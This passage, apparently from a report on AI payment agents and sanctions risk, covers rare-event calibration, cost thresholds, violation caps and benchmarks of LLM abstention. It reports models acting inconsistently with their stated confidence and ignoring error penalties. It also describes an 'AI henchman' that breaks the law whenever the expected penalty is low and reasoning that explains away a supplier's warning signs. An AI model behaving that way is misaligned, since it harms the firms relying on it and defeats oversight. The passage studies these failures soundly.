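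Common measures of forecast accuracy make the problem easy to miss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that predictions about rare events have little effect on it. If the true probability is 0.1% and the agent always gives 0.01%, its Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by less than one part in a thousand. If it always gives 1%, the added error is 100 times as large, although both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. A developer who chose among models by Brier score would therefore tend to favour those that understate the risk.

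Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted event happened. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the result is unstable when bins contain few cases. Wide bins contain more cases but can hide errors within them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on 1,367 real events, most of them in sport, and found them better calibrated than prediction-market prices. This is encouraging for ordinary forecasting, but the lowest bin ran from 0 to 10%, and 10% is 2,000 times the probability at which the firm's agent should stop paying without review.

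A firm also should not choose its threshold by maximising a standard performance score. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that, as events become rarer, maximising many of these scores leads to extreme thresholds even when the model stays the same. A threshold based on costs avoids this problem because the frequency of prohibited payees affects p but not the threshold.

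The errors also tend to be underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that trained classifiers systematically underestimate the probability of the rare class. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) describes a similar bias in logistic regression, a common statistical method, when data are few and the event is rare. It mentions a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events for each variable in the model. The firm sees about 20 prohibited invoices a year, so by that rule a year of data supports one or two variables.

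A language model's own probability estimate may also be too coarse or inaccurate to use directly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models mostly state their confidence in multiples of 5, and mostly between 80 and 100%. An agent limited to multiples of 5 could not express any doubt about a payee between zero and 5%, and 5% is 1,000 times the threshold for paying. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) found average confidence of 74 to 97% on tasks where the actual error rate ranged from 3 to 80%. Kotte tested a method that sets the abstention threshold from labelled examples instead of trusting the model's confidence, but the lowest error rate Kotte targeted was 5%.

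A good probability doesn't help if the model's choice doesn't follow from it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models decisions with two error costs, using the same threshold formula. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just given. The thresholds in that test ranged from 9% to 91%. A firm can avoid this failure by having ordinary software compare the probability with the threshold.

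A better scoring method would at least help developers choose among estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents one for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It measures errors as multiples of the true value, and the user decides how much more heavily to penalise underestimates. At one setting, a tenfold underestimate receives almost five times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate. The true probability still gets the best possible score, so the penalty does not reward deliberate exaggeration.

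Parulekar and Liu tested the score on estimates of how often small language models would produce a particular rare output. Their own method did better overall when the penalties were roughly equal, but an older method that tended to overestimate could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Computing the score requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for suppliers.

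### When the cost or the probability is wrong

The higher the estimated cost of a prohibited payment, the lower the thresholds for paying. They fall almost exactly in inverse proportion to that cost, as these three estimates show:

| Cost of a prohibited payment | Without review, refuse above | With review, pay below | Payment with no screening evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 in 401 | 1 in 1,000 | Pay |
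| $400,000 | 1 in 8,001 | 1 in 20,000 | Review |
| $10 million | 1 in 200,001 | 1 in 500,000 | Review |

The last column assumes that a reviewer is available. The agent should then refuse if the probability of a violation is above 0.6, at all three costs. A firm that is unsure of the cost should use the probability-weighted average rather than the most likely cost. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that a violation would cost $400,000 and a 10% chance that it would cost $10 million, the average is $1.36 million. The agent should then pay without review only if the probability of a violation is below 1 in 68,000.

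Errors in the probability can be just as expensive. Suppose the agent reports a 0.01% chance that each of 10,000 payees is prohibited, but the true figure is 0.1%, so about 10 of them are. If the agent can only pay or refuse, it pays them all, because 0.01% is below the threshold of 1 in 8,000. The firm expects to lose $400,000 but loses about $4 million. Refusing them all would have cost about $500,000.

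If review is available, the same error does no harm. The reported 0.01% is already above the threshold of 1 in 20,000, so the agent asks for a review, as it should at the true 0.1%. The error does damage when it pushes the estimate below the threshold. If the agent reports 1 in 25,000 and the truth is 1 in 2,500, it skips a $20 review and makes a payment with an expected loss of $160. An agent that makes the reverse error, reporting 1 in 2,500 when the truth is 1 in 25,000, wastes only $4, because it spends $20 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $16.

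*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results in classifying remote-sensing images. For the paying agent, the natural adjustment is to lower the threshold for paying and keep the threshold for refusing unchanged. If the firm suspects that its agent understates risks by up to a factor of ten, it should let the agent pay without review only when the agent's estimate of the risk is below 1 in 200,000.

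With that margin, all 180,000 unsuspicious invoices in the screening example would go to reviewers, because each has a 1 in 180,000 chance of going to a prohibited payee. The yearly cost would rise from $800,000 back to about $4 million, so evidence that the agent's small probabilities are accurate could be worth up to $3.2 million a year to this firm.

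## Whether to price the prohibited act or cap its probability

After screening, the agent in the running example still makes about one prohibited payment a year. The firm accepts this because catching that payment would mean spending $3.6 million to review 180,000 unsuspicious invoices, while the payment itself costs $400,000. Many people would object that a firm must not weigh breaking the law against its other expenses. If they are right, the firm should limit the probability of a violation, even when the limit costs more than the violations it prevents.

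### The case for a price

In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguished a price, which is money the law exacts for something it permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for something it forbids. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, gives Cooter's test for laws that are hard to classify. A price usually depends on the harm and not on the actor's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on the state of mind and need not depend on the harm. By this test, strict liability for civil wrongs is a price and negligence is a sanction.

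Much of OFAC's civil penalty system looks like a price. A firm can owe a penalty regardless of what it knew, and in ordinary cases the base amount rises with the size of the prohibited payment. A firm that includes the penalty in its costs is treating it like any other price.

There is also a practical argument for pricing violations. Any agent that makes payments accepts some chance of a violation, and a firm that won't put a figure on violations still weighs them against the expense of preventing them when it decides how many reviewers to hire. Without a common figure, it will probably do this badly. One department might spend $20 reviewing a payment with a 1 in 1 million risk while another skips a $20 review of a payment with a 1 in 1,000 risk. Moving the reviewer to the riskier payment would prevent a thousand times as many violations for the same money. A price also takes account of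 the harm that excessive caution does to lawful suppliers.

### The case for a prohibition

Under Cooter's test, OFAC's penalties aren't clearly a price. Wilful or reckless conduct can raise the base penalty for the $30,000 invoice more than sevenfold, and a wilful violation is a crime. Cooter also observed that sanctions usually create a jump in cost at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, whereas the cost of a priced good rises gradually with the amount bought. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, for example, one more percentage point of blocked ownership can turn a lawful payment into one with a $50,000 base penalty.

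Paying the penalty does not make the prohibited act lawful. Migotti (2015) argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties are not prices, and rejects the view that they are equivalent in practice because both attach costs to actions.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to software, arguing that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law and should refuse to act illegally on the principal's behalf. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. The henchman resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", a person who cares about the law only for its consequences. Their alternative draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that people who accept a rule use it to guide and judge conduct.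 They say a program need not hold that attitude as long as its designers make it behave like someone who does.

Company law supports the argument against merely pricing the prohibited act, because it doesn't rely on fines alone. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. A director who intentionally causes a company to violate the law breaches the duty of good faith, so expected profit doesn't justify approving a violation. It would be odd if a director could give a program discretion that the director doesn't have.

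The proposal mainly targets high-stakes settings such as government, where immunities often weaken liability after the event, and core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Applying it to a company's invoices extends it beyond that scope. The proposal would also place legal duties on the agent itself, which current law does not do. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for precedents in existing law, including Spanish entities that lack legal personality. A firm can adopt the proposed behaviour before lawmakers decide whether to place legal duties on agents.

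A price alone may be inadequate when the stakes are large. Suppose that the firm will lose $500,000 if it fails to pay a lawful supplier tonight, and no reviewer is available. If a violation is priced at $400,000, the agent will refuse only when the probability that the supplier is prohibited exceeds 500,000/900,000, or about 56%. It would therefore pay a supplier that had a 55% chance of being prohibited. The firm could raise the price on the ground that such a payment is reckless, but a large enough stake would produce the same result.

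The two positions are closer when risks are small. A conscientious clerk who pays a supplier that has a 1 in 1 million chance of being blocked shows no disrespect for the law. A firm that accepts a duty to refuse illegal payments still has to decide how sure the agent must be that a payment is legal.

### Why an infinite cost fails

If violations are given an infinite cost so that no benefit can outweigh one, the agent would refuse everyone, at a cost of almost $10 million a year. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, and the probability of a violation is never zero, because even a supplier that the firm has paid for 20 years might have been sold to a blocked person last night.

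An infinite cost also makes large and small risks count the same. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing among three medicines for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three would cure it, but they carry a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal reaction. The doctor should choose the safest. But if a death has infinite cost, all three medicines have the same infinite expected cost. The paying agent would face a similar tie whenever refusing was also risky, for instance if cancelling a deal meant returning a deposit to a supplier that might be blocked.

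A very large finite cost avoids the tie but can be almost as restrictive as an infinite one. At $1 trillion per violation, the agent could pay without review only if the risk of a violation were below 1 in 50 billion.

### Hard limits and their paradoxes

A hard limit is a rule that no expected benefit may outweigh. Philosophers have studied such rules in moral theories that forbid certain acts absolutely. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how these theories apply when nobody knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Their example is whether someone may kill a skier to save several people whose lives the skier threatens, when it is unclear whether the skier is threatening them intentionally.

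*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the problem to any theory in which one consideration outweighs every possible amount of another. Such a theory forbids almost everything if it prohibits any risk of the wrong, and almost nothing if it prohibits only acts that people are certain will result in the wrong, because they hardly ever are. The remaining option is a probability threshold above which no benefit can justify the act.

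Two acts can each fall within a probability limit but exceed it when combined. Suppose the firm sets a hard limit of 1 in 20,000 on the chance that an act is a violation, and two unrelated invoices each have a 1 in 30,000 chance of going to a prohibited payee. The agent may pay both separately, even a minute apart. But if the payment software puts them in a single batch, the chance that the batch contains a violation is about 1 in 15,000, so the agent must refuse it.

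The firm might reply that the limit covers the whole series of payments, however the software groups them. Huemer shows that such a limit would forbid the entire system of criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, the combined risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit. A juror who had already convicted one doubtful defendant would also need stronger evidence to convict the next. Similarly, an invoice that the agent could pay in January might be forbidden in December because of unrelated payments in between.

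Setting the limit separately for each person affected creates a different problem. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting someone with a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but permits destroying a city, because each resident faces only a 10% risk. A limit for each payment has a milder version of the same problem. A limit of 1 in 20,000 forbids one payment at 1 in 19,000 but permits 200,000 payments at 1 in 21,000, which would produce about 9.5 violations on average.

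Another suggestion is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. An agent might see a 1 in 30,000 chance of each of three problems: the payee is using an alias, it has a hidden owner, or its bank is blocked. Each risk falls below a threshold of 1 in 20,000, but together they come to about 1 in 10,000. Martin Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. This doesn't help a firm under strict liability, which can owe a penalty for an abnormal violation as well as an ordinary one.

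In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach partly defends absolute prohibitions, but proves that a prohibition cannot meet several plausible conditions at once if it depends only on each act's own risks. A prohibition can do better if it also depends on the alternatives, for example by forbidding acts that are more wrongful than necessary. But an agent that always minimised the risk of a violation before considering cost would never pay an invoice without review if a perfect reviewer were available, even if the risk was 1 in a billion.

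Huemer's own solution is to give the wrong a finite weight W, which may be very large, and to give a probability p of committing it the weight p × W. This is the expected-cost rule the agent already uses.

Hard limits are still useful if the firm ties them to facts the agent can check instead of to a probability. The firm could forbid payments to any account number on OFAC's list, payments that a reviewer has refused, and payments to any strong match that no person has cleared. Batching makes no difference to these limits, because two payments that each pass also pass together. Huemer doubts that any widely held moral theory can escape the problem by relying on conditions people are certain of, but software has an easier task because it can compare two account numbers exactly. These limits would stop the urgent $500,000 payment if the supplier was a strong match, but the firm would still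 have to price or cap the risk from payees that pass.

### Capping the total

A threshold for each payment does not control the yearly total of prohibited payments. Suppose the firm's payees were somewhat safer than in the running example, and each of its 200,000 payments had a 1 in 20,000 chance of being prohibited. The agent could pay them all without review, and the firm would expect ten prohibited payments a year, costing $4 million.

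A risk budget limits the total probability, or the expected number, of prohibited acts over a period. A budget of 0.1 a year allows one prohibited payment every ten years on average. With 200,000 payments a year, it allows an average risk of 1 in 2 million per payment.

Statisticians can express this cap as a limit on one error rate. Neyman-Pearson classification minimises one error rate while keeping the other below a chosen level, and *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) treats this as a constrained minimisation problem. Here the agent would minimise the share of lawful payees it refuses while limiting the share of prohibited payees it pays. In the running example, about 20 invoices a year are payable to prohibited payees, so a budget of 0.1 means the agent may pay at most 0.5% of them.

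*Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that learning from costs alone does not give the explicit control over the more serious error that a cap does. But a cap is hard to guarantee in practice. A developer might adjust the agent until its observed error rate falls below the limit, but *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that the true rate may still be much higher. To be 95% confident that the agent pays fewer than 0.5% of prohibited payees, the firm would have to test it on about 600 of them, 30 years' supply, without a single miss.

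Capping one error rate can also make the other unacceptably high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) lets the program leave some cases undecided and limits both error rates among the cases it decides. On data about whether criminal defendants reoffended, an ordinary Neyman-Pearson method that had to classify everyone usually kept the capped error rate below its 25% target, but the other rate was well above 25%. When the program could leave cases undecided, both rates were typically below the target. The guarantee holds even if the underlying score is inaccurate, but it requires labelled examples of both classes. The paying agent would send undecided cases to reviewers.

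A chance constraint limits the probability that a bad event happens at all. The firm might require that the chance of making any prohibited payment in a year be at most 10%. If the risks are independent, this is almost the same as capping the expected number of violations at 0.1 a year, which means a 9.5% chance of at least one. The two caps differ more when the risks are correlated. Suppose a supplier has a 1 in 1 million chance of being blocked throughout the year, and the agent pays it every month. Those payments add 12 in a million to the expected number of violations but only 1 in a million to the chance of having any. It is better to cap the expected number if each payment brings its own penalty, and the chance of any violation if most of the cost comes from opening a case.

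For an agent that acts in several steps, engineers can use a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models a sequence of choices in which each action brings a reward and affects the situation the agent faces next. The constrained version adds a limit on the expected total of some quantity, here the number of prohibited payments, and engineers look for the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit. They can therefore use it to work out when the agent should ask a supplier for ownership records before deciding whether to pay. The limit applies only on average, so an agent that made ten prohibited payments in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99 would meet a limit of 0.1 per year.

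### The price implied by a cap

A cap seems to avoid putting a price on violations, but a short argument shows that a binding cap implies one. For each invoice, let x be 1 if the agent pays without review and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the payee is prohibited, and c the expected cost of a review or needless refusal. The firm wants to minimise the total of c while keeping the total of px no higher than its budget B. The Lagrangian method moves the limit into the sum to be minimised, using a multiplier λ:

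total of c + λ × (total of px − B)

Because λB is a constant, the agent can minimise this sum one invoice at a time. Paying adds λp, reviewing adds $20 and refusing adds $50 × (1 − p). The earlier thresholds for paying, reviewing and refusing came from the same comparisons, with $400,000 in place of λ. The firm raises λ until the expected number of violations equals B. No policy within the budget can then have lower review and refusal costs, because such a policy would also have a lower total at the price λ, and the agent has already minimised that total.

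In the screening example, each of the 180,000 unsuspicious invoices has a 1 in 180,000 chance of going to a prohibited payee. A budget of 0.1 lets the agent pay 18,000 of them without review. Reviewing the other 162,000 costs $3.24 million and prevents 0.9 violations on average, or $3.6 million per violation prevented. By choosing this budget, the firm has valued a violation at nine times its own estimate of $400,000.

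This calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared 1% of the ten prohibited invoices that resemble a listed party, those errors alone would use up the whole budget.

The match between caps and prices is also imperfect. At any price below $3.6 million, the agent pays all 180,000 invoices without review, and at any higher price it pays none that way. It can pay exactly 18,000 without review only if the firm chooses among identical invoices in some other way, such as by lot. *Position* (2025) describes a similar problem in deep learning. In one of its examples, penalties below a certain level leave the model in breach of the limit, and penalties above that level make it far stricter than necessary. The Lagrangian argument is therefore a better guide to decisions about separate invoices than to training a model.

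Even when a price and a cap lead to the same decisions today, they respond differently to change:

| Change | Price of $400,000 | Budget of 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspicious invoices double | Their expected violations rise from 1 to 2 | The agent sends 180,000 more invoices to review |
| A review costs $40 instead of $20 | The limit for paying without review rises to 1 in 10,000 | Reviewers check the same invoices at twice the cost |
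| A violation costs twice as much | Once the firm updates the price, the limit falls to 1 in 40,000 | Nothing changes |

Different people also set the price and the cap. Finance staff can estimate a price from penalties and legal bills. A cap is a judgement about how many violations are tolerable, so senior managers or a regulator should set it. Cooter advised lawmakers to use sanctions when they know the right level of conduct but cannot measure the harm, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know the right level of conduct. The firm's estimates of the cost of a violation range from $60,000 to more than $2.6 million, which favours a cap. But nobody has a principled way to choose a cap of 0.1 rather than 0.2, and a firm that makes any payments cannot meet the law's own limit of zero.

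The firm should therefore use both a price and a cap. It can start with the price, calculate the expected number of violations and raise the price if that number exceeds the violation budget. Managers should see the resulting price. If they think $3.6 million is too much to spend on avoiding one violation, they can loosen the budget openly.

### Dividing the budget

The cost of staying within a budget depends heavily on how the firm divides it. Suppose half of the 180,000 unsuspicious invoices come from domestic suppliers, with a risk of 1 in 1 million each, and half from foreign suppliers, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each. Paying them all would still produce about one violation a year. The table compares four ways to apply a budget of 0.1, again assuming perfect reviewers.

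| Method | Paid without review | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---:|
| Equal limit for every payment | None | $3.6 million |
| First come, first served | About 18,000 | $3.2 million |
| Half the budget for each group | 50,000 domestic, 5,000 foreign | $2.5 million |
| One price for all payments | 90,000 domestic, 1,000 foreign | $1.8 million |

An equal limit is simple, but every invoice in the example exceeds it, so they all go to review and the budget goes unused. If invoices arrive evenly through the year, first come, first served uses up the budget in early February, and reviewers then have to check every invoice until December, including urgent ones. Giving each group half, which looks fair, allots as much of the budget to 5,000 foreign invoices as to 50,000 domestic ones.

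A single price uses the budget where it saves the most reviews. In this example the price is $2 million per violation, compared with $3.6 million when the firm could not tell the two groups apart, so better information lowers the cost of meeting the same cap. A single price also largely avoids the dependence on history that Huemer criticised, because an invoice with a given risk gets the same treatment in January and December unless the firm revises the price. An agent that handles one invoice at a time does not have access to the yearly total, so software outside the model has to track it.

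That software should subtract the estimated risk of each payment from the budget, rather than wait until violations are discovered. If the firm does discover a violation, it should investigate whether its estimates were too low. Refusing all payments for the rest of the year would not correct the estimates.

### Rare years with many violations

A cap on the expected number of violations treats one in each of ten years the same as ten in one year. Conditional value at risk puts more weight on the bad years. At the 99% level, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes.

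Two agents can average 0.1 prohibited payments a year in different ways. One has a 10% chance each year of making a single prohibited payment. The other makes none in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the remaining year it relies on an outdated list and makes 100. If each prohibited payment costs $400,000, both agents have an expected loss of $40,000 a year.

A chance constraint favours the agent with the outdated list, because its chance of any violation is only 0.1%. Conditional value at risk favours the agent that makes single mistakes, which loses $400,000 in its worst 1% of years. The agent with the outdated list loses $40 million in a tenth of its worst 1% of years and nothing in the rest, for an average loss of $4 million.

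Bank of America's and TradeStation's hundreds of violations came largely from failures of this kind. The flat figure of $400,000 probably overstates the loss when violations share one investigation, although a large number of them may make OFAC treat the case more seriously.

The main difficulty is estimating how likely these failures are. A firm's ordinary payment records may contain no example of an outdated list, so the firm has to imagine the failure and estimate how many payments would go through before someone noticed. Independent checks and early alarms reduce the loss from such a failure, even when they barely change the expected number of violations in a normal year.

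## What models do when the costs are written in their instructions

Once a firm has put a price on a violation, the simplest way to get its agent to act on that price is to write the costs, or the threshold that follows from them, into the agent's instructions. This requires no training or extra software, and the firm can change a number in seconds. But in most tests, models changed their decisions far less than the stated costs required.

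### Confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed that the tests developers use to compare models should state the penalty for errors. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing.

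Their remedy is a confidence target, an instruction added to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the error penalty. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% a penalty of 3 and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

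c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

The instructions have to state the target because the best level of caution rises with the penalty for errors. A single model can then adapt and do best under every penalty. Kalai and colleagues considered penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests, since the harm depends on the application and the user. A firm with one application and its own cost estimates doesn't have that problem.

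In the running example, paying a lawful supplier without review saves $20, and paying a prohibited one costs $399,980 more than reviewing it. The error penalty is therefore 19,999 and the confidence target is 99.995%, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 1 in 20,000. The largest finite penalty in the tests described below is 100, which corresponds to a target of about 99%.

### The rules that developers publish

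A firm gives its instructions to a model that the developer has already trained to follow broader rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few hard constraints that no instruction can remove. They prohibit extreme acts, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties or attacking critical infrastructure. They apply when the model knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an act is forbidden, and the constitution leaves less certain cases to judgement. A payment to a doubtful supplier is also a matter for judgement. For such cases, the constitution advises special caution before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. It also says that waiting for people can waste a lot of time.

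OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. It forbids the model from taking illegal actions itself, and neither developers nor users can override that rule. Its guidance on limiting side effects and asking clarifying questions depends more on the circumstances. Neither document gives a probability at which a possibly illegal payment becomes forbidden, so the firm has to supply one.

### RiskEval: penalties from 0.1 to 100

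*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) introduced RiskEval, which directly tests whether models respond to a stated penalty. Each prompt included the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and a specific penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points across prompts, for a wrong answer. The model then answered or abstained, and in some runs also stated its confidence. The questions came from a school mathematics test, a graduate-level science test and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

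Raising the penalty for a wrong answer barely changed how often the models abstained. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. If it is 70% confident, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3, compared with 0 for abstaining. The models usually answered anyway. Also telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

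The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, so a model that gets every question wrong scores about −1. In the last column, outside code determined whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
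|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
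| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the threshold in outside code raised every score by between 0.31 and 0.69, but all the scores stayed below the zero a model would get by never answering. The code corrected the models' decisions using their stated confidence, which it could not correct. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 80 percentage points, so the code often let it answer when it was wrong. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because its low confidence made the code withhold nearly all its answers.

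Overconfidence also makes the consistency column easy to misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions were the most consistent with its stated probabilities, but it still scored poorly because those probabilities were often high enough to justify answering. A firm that checks only this consistency could approve an agent whose confidence is routinely too high.

### UtilityBench: questions with different costs

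RiskEval applies one penalty to every question in a run, while *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own cost of error. Half the questions have answers. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should decline, ask for clarification or correct the premise.

Lei and colleagues set the costs using best-worst scaling, a survey method that replaces ratings with comparisons. Language models judged four questions at a time, choosing the one on which an error would do the most harm and the one on which it would do the least. A statistical model then combined these choices into a single scale. When 25 people made the same kind of comparison on 1,500 questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ranking.

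A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a needless refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is set for each question. The model should therefore answer an answerable question when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). If a wrong answer loses 20 points, that threshold is 86%. The main measure, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for models that put their most valuable answers ahead of their heavily penalized mistakes.

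The 20 models tested included GPT-5 through GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 Flash through 3.6 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any other model, but declined only 62% of the questions it should have. It scored 0.730, slightly below the older GPT-5 at 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 0.823. It answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 92% of the others.

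Lei and colleagues also tested four models with and without extended reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Reasoning | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions declined | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 61% | 79% | 0.699 |
| | High | 77% | 63% | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 58% | 86% | 0.727 |
| | On | 76% | 68% | 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Off | 68% | 85% | 0.768 |
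| | On | 75% | 76% | 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Off | 60% | 82% | 0.748 |
| | On | 74% | 58% | 0.691 |

Reasoning helped the models solve more problems, but it also made them answer more often, including when no answer was justified. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out for two models, and MiMo did worse overall. This is probably because a model that works longer on a question more often arrives at something that looks like an answer. An agent that makes payments could similarly find an innocent explanation for each warning sign about a doubtful supplier.

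Asking models to consider the consequences did not reliably help. In a separate comparison of four models, a simple hint about refusing raised every model's score, by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to assess the risk of each question before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score more than the hint did. It worked less well than the hint for the other three, and two of those scored barely higher than with no extra instruction.

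These rankings don't transfer directly to payments. Half the questions in UtilityBench call for a refusal, compared with 1 payee in 10,000 in the running example, so a model that refuses readily does much better on the benchmark than it would in the firm's accounts department. The rankings also depend on the penalty for a needless refusal. They were fairly stable when the penalty was between 0.5 and 4 points, but changed substantially at 16 points or more.

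### Naming the option matters more than the number

If models respond to a hint but not to a penalty, the wording of their instructions may affect them more than the penalty itself. In November, Moon (2026) tested the two effects separately in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each version answered short factual questions under a confidence target like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed.

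At a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase in the target made the models abstain slightly less.

Some individual decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate. A model that declines a question at a target of 50% should also decline it at 90%, but on 40% of the questions, one version declined at a lower target and answered at a higher one. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the target. Eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, also showed little change in how often they abstained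 once the prompt named that option.

The rise from 20% to 91% alone doesn't show that the instruction made the agent sensitive to risk. If the firm's agent sent 91% of 200,000 invoices to review, the reviews would cost $3.64 million a year, almost as much as reviewing every invoice.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they changed the points stated to GPT-5 mini. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. It withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raised the correct threshold to 99.4%, but the model still withheld only 47% of those answers. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40, it withheld 78%.

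The last result shows that the model responds to the reward but does not correctly calculate when to answer. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions that it would have got right.

Besides stating the points, I-CALM asks for the model's confidence and gives general principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. On GPT-5 mini, removing the request for confidence cut the share of questions answered from 56% to 25%, and the model became worse at choosing which answers to withhold. Removing the principles led to more wrong answers. Even with the full prompt, 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Applying a simple external threshold to the model's stated confidence gave a slightly lower error rate, 32.3%, with the same number of questions answered.

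### Evidence that confidence does control abstention

In March 2026, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models' doubt does affect whether they abstain, despite what these results might suggest. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

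GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. It abstained about half the time at 77% confidence and less often at higher confidence.

To test whether confidence affects Gemma's decision to abstain, the researchers calculated the average difference between its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted that difference as it processed new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7% under the strongest push toward high confidence, so confidence does influence the decision.

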